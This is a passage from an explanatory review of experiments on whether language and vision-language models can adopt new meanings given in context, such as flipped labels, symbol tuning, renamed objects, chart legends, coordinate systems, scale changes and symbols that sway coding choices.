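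Random labels almost always reduced the probability the models gave to the correct answer on tasks they could do, even when accuracy hardly changed. With flipped labels, accuracy rose significantly above guessing across models and tasks, which contradicts the claim that small models do not change their predictions. But the models stayed less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and this gap levelled off as more examples were added. Telling the models about the flip helped at first, then made no further difference.

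Kossen and colleagues conclude that learned meanings have a lasting effect that examples in the prompt cannot overcome. Their results support this for the models they tested, up to the number of examples that fitted in the prompt. They also found that nearly all the models could learn to tell which of two people had written a private message, a task that could not have been in the training data. So the lasting effect appears to come from a competing meaning rather than a general inability to learn from examples.

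The order of the examples also mattered. Kossen and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, with the ordinary ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The models tended to follow whichever labelling came last, whereas a learner that treats order as irrelevant would give the same answers in all three cases. Still, favouring recent examples makes sense if a meaning can change partway through a document, and Widmer and Kubat's algorithms also favoured them.

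Later work found that size does matter, though there may not be a threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples per prompt and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. Larger models again overrode learned meanings more readily, but they were also more easily misled by wrong labels. Both results may reflect the same ability to follow the labels in the prompt. If a user mislabels some examples by accident, a model that relies on the learned meaning will do better than one that follows the labels.

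Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than the largest PaLM. Across this range, the preference for the flipped label rose together with the strength of certain components that counteract a word's ordinary meaning. This fits a gradual change better than an ability that only very large models have.

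### Why size helped here but hurt on Redefine

Larger models did worse on Redefine, the early test that stated a new meaning for a symbol or word. One explanation is that a Redefine prompt contains only one statement of the new meaning, while each prompt in the 2023 flipped-label study contained 32 examples of it. A larger model might have a stronger tendency to use the old meaning but also learn more from each example.

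Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the effect of size. Suppose a small model starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the old meaning, and each example multiplies the odds of the new meaning by 1.05. A large model starts at 999 to 1, and each example multiplies the odds of the new meaning by 1.5. After one example, the new meaning has a probability of 10% in the small model and 0.15% in the large one. After 32 examples, its probability is 35% in the small model and 99.8% in the large one.

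A single solved example stopped PaLM's decline on Redefine, which is consistent with this explanation, though the example probably helped by clarifying the task. A reader might not be sure whether to follow an isolated sentence redefining π, but 32 examples with flipped labels make it fairly clear how the writer wants the text to continue.

Small models may also have scored well on Redefine just by repeating a number from the prompt. Repeating a label gives no such advantage in a flipped-label prompt where both labels appear equally often.

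### *Semantic Anchors*

Many people use open models far smaller than the largest PaLM. Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* and concluded that examples in a prompt cannot override the labels' usual meanings.

The study used eight datasets: two on the sentiment of film reviews, two on whether one sentence follows from another, two on whether sentences are paraphrases, one on hate speech and one on news topics. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples, with either correct or systematically changed labels. The change swapped the labels in datasets with two, and replaced each label with the next in a cycle in datasets with three or four, so an article about sport might be labelled "business".

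Krishna Kumar measured how often each model's answers matched the true label, the answer it gave without examples, and the label the examples called for. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly 0% for every model and dataset. However, it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the changed label, which always differ, so even a model that flipped every label perfectly would score 0%.

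The accuracy figures are more informative because, for the two sentiment datasets, subtracting the accuracy with flipped examples from 100% gives the share of answers that followed the flip.

| Model | SST-2, 1 example | SST-2, 8 examples | IMDB, 1 example | IMDB, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 22% | 63% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 13% | 53% | 10% | 52% |
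| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 39% | 8% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% | 8% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16% | 33% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 18% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 37% | 7% | 43% |

On SST-2, the average share rose from 15% with one example to 42% with eight. The base Llama model came closest to a complete flip. Its accuracy was 91.9% with eight correct examples and 37.4% with eight flipped ones, which is about two-thirds of the way. Its instruction-tuned version followed the flip less often, like the tuned PaLM models. Size had no clear effect among the three Gemma models.

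Most of these shares were still rising at eight examples, so the experiment does not show where they would have levelled off. Each sentiment prompt also began by telling the model to classify the review as positive or negative, which conflicted with the flipped labels that followed. A model that followed this instruction over the examples would not have been clearly wrong. The IMDB figures need some extra caution because the study shortened long prompts by cutting text from the beginning, so prompts with eight full reviews could have lost the instruction and the earliest examples.

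A high share of answers matching the flipped labels on the hate-speech dataset is not good evidence of override either. With eight flipped examples, 64% of Gemma 3 1B's answers matched the flipped labels, but 70% already matched them with no examples, because the model was right by the original labels only 30% of the time.

The tasks with more than two labels support Krishna Kumar's view better. On news topics, 44% of the answers from the instruction-tuned Llama 8B matched the true label, 21% matched the changed label and 35% matched neither. The model had partly lost the old meanings without learning the new ones. This may be partly because eight examples are too few. If the four topics are equally common, about 38% of random sets of eight leave out at least one topic.

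Krishna Kumar argues more broadly that examples adjust how a model applies a learned meaning but do not replace it, partly by citing a result from the instruction-tuned Llama model. With correct SST-2 examples, 86% of its answers were both correct and the same as its answers without examples. The model was about 90% accurate without examples and 92.5% with them. Two unrelated classifiers with those accuracies would both be correct about 84% of the time, so the overlap is weak evidence about how examples work.

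On one of the paraphrase datasets, eight correct examples raised accuracy from 41% to 78% and changed 65% of the answers. Examples with flipped labels also raised accuracy, to 72%, which is consistent with the finding by Min and colleagues that wrong labels can still convey the format of a task. The study shows that eight examples often leave small models divided between the old and new meanings, but it doesn't show that these models are unable to switch fully to the new one.

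### Other architectures and longer prompts

The models discussed so far are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at each earlier part of the prompt. State-space models instead compress the text into a running summary of fixed size, and hybrid models combine the two approaches. A model that can look back at individual examples might follow a flip more easily.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They changed the labels in 16 datasets, consistently across the examples and the test items, and used 4 to 32 examples per prompt. All seven models did better on the changed labels than they did without examples. The transformers improved most as examples were added.

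The team concludes that all the models can learn associations that were absent from their training data. But it reports gains over a baseline without examples, and that baseline can be very low when labels are flipped. A model that is 80% accurate on ordinary labels would start at 20% on flipped ones. If it then guessed at random, it would reach 50%, a gain of 30 points, without learning the new meaning. So the gains show that in every architecture, flipped examples weaken the meaning learned in training, but they don't necessarily show that the new meaning replaces it.

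More examples might complete the change to the new meaning, and prompts can now hold far more of them than in the experiments of 2023. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that performance on many datasets with large sets of labels kept improving up to thousands of examples. Shuffling the examples also mattered less in long prompts than in short ones. These results concern long prompts in general, so they do not settle whether the plateau that Kossen and colleagues found for flipped labels would disappear with more examples.

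### Training a model to treat labels as arbitrary

Fine-tuning is a more direct remedy when a model does not follow the examples in its prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this on a task of determining whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the correct answer was "No" when it did and "Yes" when it did not. Prompt examples alone gave very poor results. Fine-tuning did significantly better, particularly when the fine-tuning prompts also contained examples.

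But fine-tuning on one flipped task teaches the model only one new labelling, which is no help if the labels change again. Symbol tuning instead trains a model to infer the meaning of any label from the examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, removed the instructions from 22 classification datasets and replaced the labels with random ones from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. A positive review might be labelled "foo" in one prompt and something else in another, so the model could infer what each label meant only from the examples in the prompt, which had 2 to 10 per label.

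They applied symbol tuning to instruction-tuned PaLM models, then tested them on datasets and symbols not used in that tuning. The first two result columns give average accuracy on 11 datasets before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would average 42.4%. The last column gives the average gain in following flipped labels on the two-label datasets.

| Parameters | Ordinary labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, no instructions | Gain on flipped labels |
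|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% | 26.5 points |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 33.7 points |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% | 34.0 points |

The models improved on flipped labels even though symbol tuning never included any. They had learned something more general about labels that carried over to words with a strong learned meaning. They also improved on tasks such as removing the last element of a list, where the 8-billion-parameter model gained 18.2 points, although the tuning data contained no such tasks.

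On average, however, the tuned models still did not follow flipped labels significantly more often than chance. They had started far below chance, so most of the gain came from no longer answering by the old meaning. On three of the datasets, they followed the new meaning much more often than chance. Symbol tuning roughly restored the ability that PaLM had before instruction tuning.

Tuning also made the smallest model worse with ordinary labels, by 6.3 points with instructions and 7.3 without. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. Tuning on only one or two datasets can have a similar effect. A model that treats every label as arbitrary ignores useful information whenever a label has its usual meaning, which is most of the time.

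Symbol tuning takes fairly little compute. Most of the change came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and 1,000 steps took about 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the largest. Mixing in ordinary instruction data gave similar results on unrelated labels, but the models followed flipped labels better when symbol-tuning data made up a larger share of the mixture.

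### Training data in which meanings vary

Ordinary text may already provide some of this training, because many words mean different things in different documents. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied the effect under controlled conditions in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used pictures of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. They gave a small transformer eight labelled pictures and had it label a ninth.

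In the basic version, each character had the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. To test in-context learning, the team showed it four examples each of two new characters and randomly assigned the characters the labels 0 and 1. The model then had to label another picture of one of them, which it could do only by using the examples.

In one experiment, each character had several possible labels, and the team picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout. Models trained on more labels per character learned better from examples. Other helpful properties were many rare characters, greater variation between drawings of the same character, and "burstiness", meaning that a character tends to appear several times in one sequence and not at all in most others. Recurrent networks, an older type of model, did not learn from examples even with the same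 data and about as many parameters.

These properties generally made the model worse at recalling labels from training. It could both recall labels and learn new ones from examples when the frequencies of the characters were skewed roughly as they are for words in natural languages, with a few very common characters and many rare ones. Even then, it memorised only the labels of the common characters. A reader needs a similar combination of abilities, since most words keep their usual meaning and a few change.

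Chan and colleagues also assigned new labels to characters that the model had seen in training, and it did about as well on these as on new characters. But their scoring made it easier for the model to appear to override the old labels, because they compared only the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1. A model that gave a much higher probability to a character's old label could still be counted as correct.

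*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses artificial training text whose properties include symbols that change meaning between documents. It notes that without rare symbols, burstiness and variation within classes, in-context learning appears only after much more training or not at all.

In a more extreme design, no symbol has a lasting meaning. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on products in finite groups. A finite group is a limited set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 under addition that wraps back to 0 after 2. Sixteen symbols stood for the elements, and the team reassigned them at random for every sequence.

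Suppose that in one sequence a stands for 1, b for 2 and c for 0. The prompt might contain "ab = c, aa = b, cb = b", and the model has to complete "bb =". Since the order doesn't matter in this group, ba is c and bc is b. Combining b with different elements must give different results, so bb can only be a. (As numbers, 2 + 2 wraps around to 1.) The model can work this out without having seen these symbols used this way before.

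Accuracy rose with the number of facts in the sequence and became nearly perfect, including on questions that the model could not answer by copying an earlier fact. Accuracy on those questions improved abruptly during training. The model also did almost perfectly on eight-element groups that were absent from its training data. It did worse on structures that satisfy fewer of the group rules, and it failed on magmas, which have no rules beyond closure, so nothing can be deduced from the earlier facts.

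Todd and colleagues also wrote sequences that each tested one way of finding the answer. With 50 facts in the sequence, the model scored 97% to 100% on copying a fact, reversing the order of a fact, recognising the element that changes nothing (c in the example), and ruling out answers that were already taken. But it scored only 60% when it had to chain several facts together, and 57% when the sequence contained 100 facts. So a model can learn new meanings from context almost perfectly and still have trouble using them in several steps of reasoning.

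No symbol in this experiment keeps a meaning long enough for the model to learn it. The experiment therefore shows that transformers can work without fixed meanings, but not that they can set aside a meaning that has long been reliable. A language model also cannot be trained only this way, because it would never learn what ordinary words mean.

### How varied the training tasks need to be

All these methods depend on transfer from the meanings a model was trained on to new ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, examined how much variety in training this requires. They trained small transformers on tasks where the output is a weighted sum of ten input numbers. In each task, the model has to infer the hidden weights from up to 50 examples.

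The weights of each task form an arrow of fixed length in ten-dimensional space. Similar tasks have arrows that point in similar directions. Opposite arrows give outputs of opposite sign for every input, which is the numerical equivalent of flipping the labels. Goddard and colleagues trained each model only on tasks whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a central one, then tested it on tasks with arrows in all directions.

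When the angle was less than about 120°, the models did well inside the training range and worse outside it. Above that, they did about equally well in every direction, including directly opposite the central arrow. When the team added random noise to the outputs, the change came at about 135° instead.

The models generalised to tasks they had never seen, but training left out less of the space than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of it, and about 99% lie within 135°. A range below 90° contains no pairs of opposite directions, but a range of 120° contains many, so the models that handled reversed tasks had met plenty of other reversals in training.

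The number of distinct training tasks also mattered. Other models were trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, and those trained on too few memorised them and did badly even on new tasks from the same range. Models generalised beyond that range only when they were trained on many tasks that covered a wide range of directions.

These results qualify the earlier conclusion that a learner can never adopt a meaning to which it gives zero prior probability, however many examples support it. An ideal Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training range would always choose an arrow within that range. The transformers began to outperform this learner outside the range at a training angle of only about 45°, because they had learned the training distribution imperfectly.

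Variety also had a drawback. Models trained on a range of up to about 90° needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, on test tasks from that range. Models trained on a wide range lost most of this advantage and performed much like least squares. A language model probably faces a similar trade-off, since strong expectations about what words mean let it understand ordinary text quickly but make unusual meanings harder to learn. The 120° threshold does not carry over to language, because there is no obvious way to measure the angle between two meanings of a word.

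## Experiments that rename objects and redefine visual marks

When a prompt includes an image, a model has to connect any new meaning to something in the image. A wrong answer may therefore occur because the model used the old meaning or because it applied the new one to the wrong part of the image.

### New names for familiar and unfamiliar objects

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to pictures of 90 things. Thirty are familiar objects and animals, such as a chair, which became a "blomwich". Another 30 combine familiar things, such as a boar with a toaster, or a lion with bird feathers. The last 30 resemble nothing that exists. Because some of the objects already have a name and others don't, the design extends the comparison between "fork" and "dax" to pictures.

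The team then altered each picture in 11 ways, such as shifting its colours, removing parts or deforming its shape, in up to 20 steps of increasing strength. The resulting Novel Visual References Dataset contains 19,176 images. The team tested three open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2-VL, Idefics-3 and Molmo-2) and two closed ones (GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Stronger models have since replaced most of them.

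The team tested the models in three ways. In the naming test, a model received the original picture with its invented name, mixed in with four similar-looking pictures that had ordinary one-word captions. It then had to complete the caption for an altered version of the original. The second test used the same pictures, but the team measured the probability that the model assigned to the invented name, which was possible only for the open models. In the third test, the model received only the original and the altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the invented name.

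In the naming test, all five models used the invented name least often for familiar objects, more often for combined objects, and most often for new ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to use ordinary names, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the invented ones most. The probabilities of the invented names followed much the same pattern, and they stayed low for familiar objects however much the picture had changed.

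Tür and colleagues compare this with children's mutual exclusivity bias, the tendency to assume that each object has only one name. The bias helps children work out what an unclear word refers to. For example, if a parent asks for "the dax" and a child with this bias sees a fork and a strange tool, the child will hand over the tool.

The parallel with the models is only partial, because it is clear in the naming test what "blomwich" refers to. The model has to choose between two names for a chair, and "chair" is still a good one, since nothing in the prompt rules it out. A new object has no ordinary name that could be used instead of the invented one. The experiment by Goworek and Dubossarsky had a similar problem, in that a rule about interpreting a word did not determine which word to use. Low use of "blomwich" therefore doesn't show that a model failed to learn it.

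The other pictures in the prompt may have made this worse. The team chose the four that looked most like the target, so for a chair they were probably pictures of other chairs, captioned as chairs. When the team instead chose pictures at random or by similar colours, Qwen2-VL used the invented names 6% to 10% more often. A better test of override would be to tell the model that "chair" is no longer the right name, or to show it several objects and ask which one is the blomwich.

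Training can also help a model match an unfamiliar name to the right pictures. In *Seeing Before Naming*, Adineera and Kim (2026) trained new internal representations of category names for a model that matches pictures with text. With 16 photographs per category, their method averaged 74.35% accuracy on four collections, including insects and landmarks, compared with 72.45% for an earlier name-learning method. The gain is small, and the model's original training data may have included some of the categories.

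### How far a new name extends

The rating test is a fairer test of whether a model accepts a new name, because the ordinary name is no longer a possible answer. Thirty English speakers answered the same question about 800 pairs of pictures, and each pair received three ratings (2,400 in total).

People and models mostly agreed about which changes mattered. Removing parts, adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, while changing the colour had little effect. The correlation between human and model ratings across kinds and strengths of change ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini.

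However, the models extended the new names further than people did. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating was below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

At the final step, people also rated altered new objects about two points lower than altered familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings of the two hardly differed. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of a familiar kind as having an underlying identity that survives changes in appearance, while models rely mainly on visual similarity. A simpler explanation is that people know how much chairs can vary but have seen only one example of the new object, so they have less reason to extend its name to something that looks different.

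Some of the models' high ratings may reflect a tendency to agree. The team showed Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same invented name. Its most common rating was 3, but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6, or "agree". No human participant failed the attention checks, which used a few unrelated pairs. Most of the model's wrong 6s came when the second picture showed a new object, as if it accepted any invented name for any unfamiliar object. The same tendency could have inflated the use of invented names for new objects in the naming test.

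When the team checked 100 of the more complex picture alterations by hand, 18 were faulty, for example because the image generator had removed one part and added another.

### Chart legends that change the right answer

A chart's legend defines what its marks mean. If it pairs the blue line with "Finance" and the orange line with "Health", a question about Finance is about the blue line. Swapping the two labels makes the same question about the orange line, although neither line has moved.

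Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used such edits in *LegendBench* to test whether models really use legends. The benchmark has 26,689 test items based on 900 charts of seven types, including line, bar and pie charts. Some edits change which label belongs to which mark, so the model has to follow the new pairing. Others only move the legend, shrink it or reorder its entries, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

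The table gives percentage scores for the seven strongest of the twelve models. "Reading" means reporting what is in the legend, and "matching" means finding the corresponding mark in the chart. The last two columns show how often a model correctly kept or updated its answer.

| Model | All questions | Reading the legend | Matching it to marks | Answer must stay | Answer must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
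| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.8 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6 | 86.2 | 69.0 | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.1 | 80.6 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 64.6 | 78.7 | 62.6 | 59.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.2 | 76.8 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 47.9 | 46.0 |

All seven models read the legend better than they matched it to the chart. The difference was 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 for GPT-5.6-sol, but 23 for Qwen3-8B. Extracting values from the chart was harder still. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 75.2% of legend entries to the right marks but extracted 47.6% of values correctly. The benchmark also links questions into chains that cover each step towards a final answer, and GPT-5.6-sol answered every question correctly in 52.4% of chains.

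Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are considerably better at keeping an answer than at changing one. This is clearly true of GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.6V, but two other models did about equally well on both, and GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better when the answer had to change.

The edits that change the answer may also be harder for reasons unrelated to meaning. One of them gives the marks similar colours, which would make them hard to tell apart under any legend. Both scores also depend on general accuracy, since a model that misreads values will fail in either case.

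The other five models, four of which specialise in charts, scored at most 15.8% when the answer had to change. One of them, ChartMLLM, scored 80.7% when the answer had to stay the same but got only 9.1% of all questions right, so the 80.7% probably counts answers that were wrong both times.

These legends rarely contradict a learned meaning. Blue, for example, has no usual connection with finance, so most of the difficulty seems to come from connecting a label to its mark. Qwen3.5-27B also did worse with textures than with colours. In bar, pie and area charts that used colour, it scored 100% on reading the legend and 80% on matching. With textures such as stripes and dots, it scored 83% and 50%.

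In one experiment, a learned habit did interfere with reading the chart. Chart designers sometimes list legend entries in the same order as the lines, with the highest line first. Zhang and colleagues rotated the entries and asked Qwen3.5-27B for the rank of a particular series. It was right 58% of the time when the entry's place in the legend matched the rank, but only 30% when it didn't. On the mismatched charts, 36% of its answers gave the entry's place in the legend instead.

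The team also hid parts of the legend, which made some questions unanswerable. Qwen3.5-27B declined to answer 2% of these when only the relevant entry was missing, and 18% when the whole legend was missing, compared with 77% in the main benchmark. The result must therefore depend heavily on which charts and questions the test includes.

Further training Qwen3-8B on examples of the skills it was worst at raised its score on the matching step from 52.9% to 69.0%. The same amount of training on random examples raised it to 61.5%. Accuracy on ChartQA, a separate test with real charts, rose slightly after the targeted training and fell slightly after the random training.

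### Numbers that models read in a familiar system

Coordinates show more clearly how a new meaning can compete with a learned one. The pair (500, 500) can refer to the point 500 pixels from the left and top edges of a picture, or to the picture's centre if coordinates run from 0 to 999 whatever its size. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models Is a Readout Limit*, compared the two coordinate systems by asking models where a named object was in each of 200 photographs.

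The answer options were the nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid. The prompt described them with English names such as "top-left", with pixel coordinates, or with coordinates from 0 to 999. Prompts with coordinates also explained the coordinate system. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 11.1%.

| Model | English names | Pixels | 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
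| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0 | 13.5 | 19.0 |

The two Qwen models were almost equally good with English names, but each did far better with the coordinate system it was trained on than with the other. According to their developers' reports, Qwen2.5-VL was trained with pixel coordinates and Qwen3-VL with coordinates from 0 to 1,000.

Qwen2.5-VL's 5.0% is well below chance, so it was not guessing at random. On 53.0% of the photographs, it chose the option that would be closest to the object if its numbers were pixel coordinates, compared with about 12% expected by coincidence. For example, if the object is in the exact centre of a photograph 640 pixels wide and 426 high, the correct option is (500, 500), but as a pixel position that point lies below the bottom edge. The option closest to the object is then (166, 167), which under the stated rule means the top-left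 cell.

This looks like a failure to override, since the model used the meaning it had learned for the numbers instead of the one the prompt gave. Qwen3-VL made the reverse mistake with pixel coordinates on 28.0% of photographs, compared with about 11% expected by coincidence. InternVL3, Gemini and GPT-4o did not show this pattern. An effect this large is unlikely to be an accident, but Frontera Del Valle thought of this test only after seeing the results and rejecting ten other explanations, so it needs repeating on new data.

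Another experiment put coordinates and English names in conflict. Each option paired one cell's coordinates with the name of a different cell, such as the centre's coordinates with "middle-left", so the coordinates and the name pointed to different options. A similar experiment with coloured squares paired colour names with hue angles, which are positions on a colour wheel. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

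| What the options paired with a wrong name | Followed the numbers | Followed the name | Followed neither | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates from 0 to 999 | 45.0% | 14.0% | 41.0% | 11.1% |
| Pixel coordinates | 16.0% | 25.0% | 59.0% | 11.1% |
| Hue angles | 5.1% | 75.1% | 19.8% | 16.7% |

The model followed the familiar coordinate system over the names, but it followed the names over pixels and hue angles, so it had no general preference for words over numbers. The prompts contradict themselves, so neither answer is right. The experiment therefore measures which of two cues influences a model more, not whether a model can follow a clear rule.

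Influence in the conflict test is also a poor guide to accuracy. Frontera Del Valle tested two more systems, percentages and grid references such as A1. Their numbers had less influence than pixels in that test, so the advance prediction was that they would also be less accurate. Both were more accurate, at 23.0% for percentages and 31.0% for grid references.

Frontera Del Valle argues that coordinates cause trouble mainly when they are in the answer options. When the question gave a position in pixels and asked which of six objects was there, Qwen3-VL was right 92.5% of the time, only 3.5 points less than with English names. But it was still right 93.5% of the time when each position had the wrong name attached. Most of the listed objects were probably not in the photograph, so the model could often answer without using the position. In the paper's sample question, the alternatives to a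 microwave include a kite and a baseball glove.

Larger models had less trouble. Among replies that contained a readable answer, Gemini was right 94.5% of the time with English names, and its accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points with pixels. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall significantly, but it was low in every system. All the photographs came from one dataset. The main model was small and ran at reduced numerical precision, although higher precision slightly widened the gap between names and pixels.

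### Familiar objects with an unusual size

A video of a rolling billiard ball is not enough to determine the ball's speed in metres per second, because a small ball close to the camera can look the same as a huge one far away. If the prompt gives the ball's diameter, a model can use it to convert distances in the picture into real ones. If the stated diameter is then made 20 times larger, the model's estimate of the speed should also be 20 times higher.

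Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, tested this with eight models and 159 questions about videos. They multiplied every length, speed and distance in the prompt by the same factor, from 0.01 to 100, so the prompt stayed consistent with the video. This resembles redefining π or the length of a minute, except that the model has to recognise an object to know its usual value. They instructed the models to trust the supplied values even when they were untypical, so a model that corrected the size of an implausibly large billiard ball was disobeying its instructions.

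The team measured how closely each answer followed the change. Multiplying the supplied values by α multiplies a model's answer by roughly αˢ, where s is the response slope. The slope is 1 if the answer changes in proportion to the values and 0 if it doesn't change at all. When α is 10 and s is 0.7, the answer grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5.

GLM-4.6V, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-235B had median slopes close to 0.7, meaning that a tenfold change in scale typically moved their answers about fivefold. The other four models had median slopes from 0.83 (Qwen3-VL-32B) to 0.94 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), or changes of about seven to nine times. Slopes varied widely between questions, falling below 0.5 on 16% to 39% of them, depending on the model.

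All eight models were most accurate at the true scale. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 52.6 out of 100 there but about 29 when the values were a hundred times too small or too large.

The models' learned knowledge of typical object sizes probably explains part of this. The median slope across models was 0.42 for ordinary internet footage, where objects are easy to recognise, and 0.93 for clips with the background removed. Most models also had low slopes when the prompt gave a speed or acceleration and asked for an object's size, where that knowledge would interfere most.

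But another test suggests that the models have a more basic problem with units. Tan and colleagues rewrote the reference length in a different unit, for example 10 mm instead of 1 cm, which shouldn't affect the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer only 13% to 30% of the time, and their answers changed by more than a factor of two in 40% to 58% of cases. Neither version conflicts with what the models have learned about the object, so learned sizes can't be the whole explanation.

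The same two models also failed to apply physical rules they knew. For example, a sliding block's stopping distance does not depend on its mass. On all 87 questions that asked by what factor an outcome would change in cases like this one, both models correctly answered that it would not change. When the team asked for the outcome in metres before and after the change, Gemini's answer moved by more than 10% in 95% of cases, and Qwen's in 77%. The earlier Bayesian calculation assumed that a model that has inferred a new meaning will also use it, but these results show that a model can know a rule and still fail to apply it.

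The team also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B without knowing the correct answers. It asked the model each question once at the true scale, then multiplied the supplied values by a factor and trained the model to give its earlier answer multiplied by the same factor. On new simulated videos, the median slope rose from 0.66 to 0.94. On the 159 original questions, which look quite different from the simulated training videos, it rose only from 0.33 to 0.57, and average accuracy across scales rose from 17.1 to 23.4.

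When the team changed the supplied values but kept the target answer fixed, the slope fell to 0.06, so the model had learned to ignore the scale. Like symbol tuning, the method works by varying a meaning during training so that the model has to take it from the prompt. It also had a similar drawback, as accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.3 points when the supplied values were half the true ones, which is still fairly close to the normal scale. A model can also have a slope of exactly 1 while its answers are wrong by the same factor at every scale.

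### A red heart that leads to recursive code

So far, a person has always supplied the new meaning. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for meanings that models already attach to simple symbols.

Researchers asked models to write a short program that lists the values in a branching data structure. The program could be recursive, calling itself on each branch, or iterative, using a loop, and both solutions are equally good. Each prompt began with a picture of a coloured shape and an instruction to choose one of the two strategies while looking at it. The researchers combined 24 shapes with 12 colours to make 288 symbols, and collected 20 programs per symbol from each model.

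Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never wrote recursive code without a picture, but always did with a picture of a red heart. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote recursive code 40% of the time without a picture. Averaged over all 12 colours, hearts raised the share of recursive programs by 79 percentage points for Claude and 54 for GPT-5.4. Triangles raised Claude's share by 83 points. Gemini responded to particular combinations of colour and shape, such as a pink plus sign or a cyan spiral, and its largest increase was 50 points.

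Random noise and photographs of animals had no effect on Claude or GPT-5.4 and only a slight effect on Gemini. Written descriptions such as "an image of a pink heart" did not reproduce the effect. Across symbols, the correlation between a picture's effect and its description's effect was between −0.05 and 0.31.

The effect depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. A model that has to base an arbitrary choice on a picture of a heart must find some connection, however far-fetched. When the team removed the instruction to choose, the effect almost disappeared for Claude and GPT-5.4. Some symbols still had large effects when the prompt included the picture without mentioning it, with increases of up to 100 points for Claude, 60 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5.4. But these were mostly not the symbols that worked when the prompt mentioned the picture.

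The symbols had large effects, but it is less clear whether the models can report this influence. Claude returned no record of its reasoning. When the team asked directly what a heart suggested, Claude and GPT-5.4 nearly always said that love is linked to recursion, so they could report this association. But across the full set of symbols, direct answers were only weakly correlated with behaviour (0.22 to 0.31). For example, Claude interpreted one plain triangle as a sign of iteration, yet always wrote recursive code after seeing it.

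Tartaglini and colleagues examined Gemini's reasoning for symbols that changed the share of recursive programs by at least 10 percentage points. In 71.5% of these cases, the reasoning described the symbol as irrelevant. This figure probably overstates the problem. With 20 programs per symbol and a normal recursion rate of 40%, a symbol with no effect would reach the threshold about half the time by chance, so the reasoning was probably correct in some of these cases.

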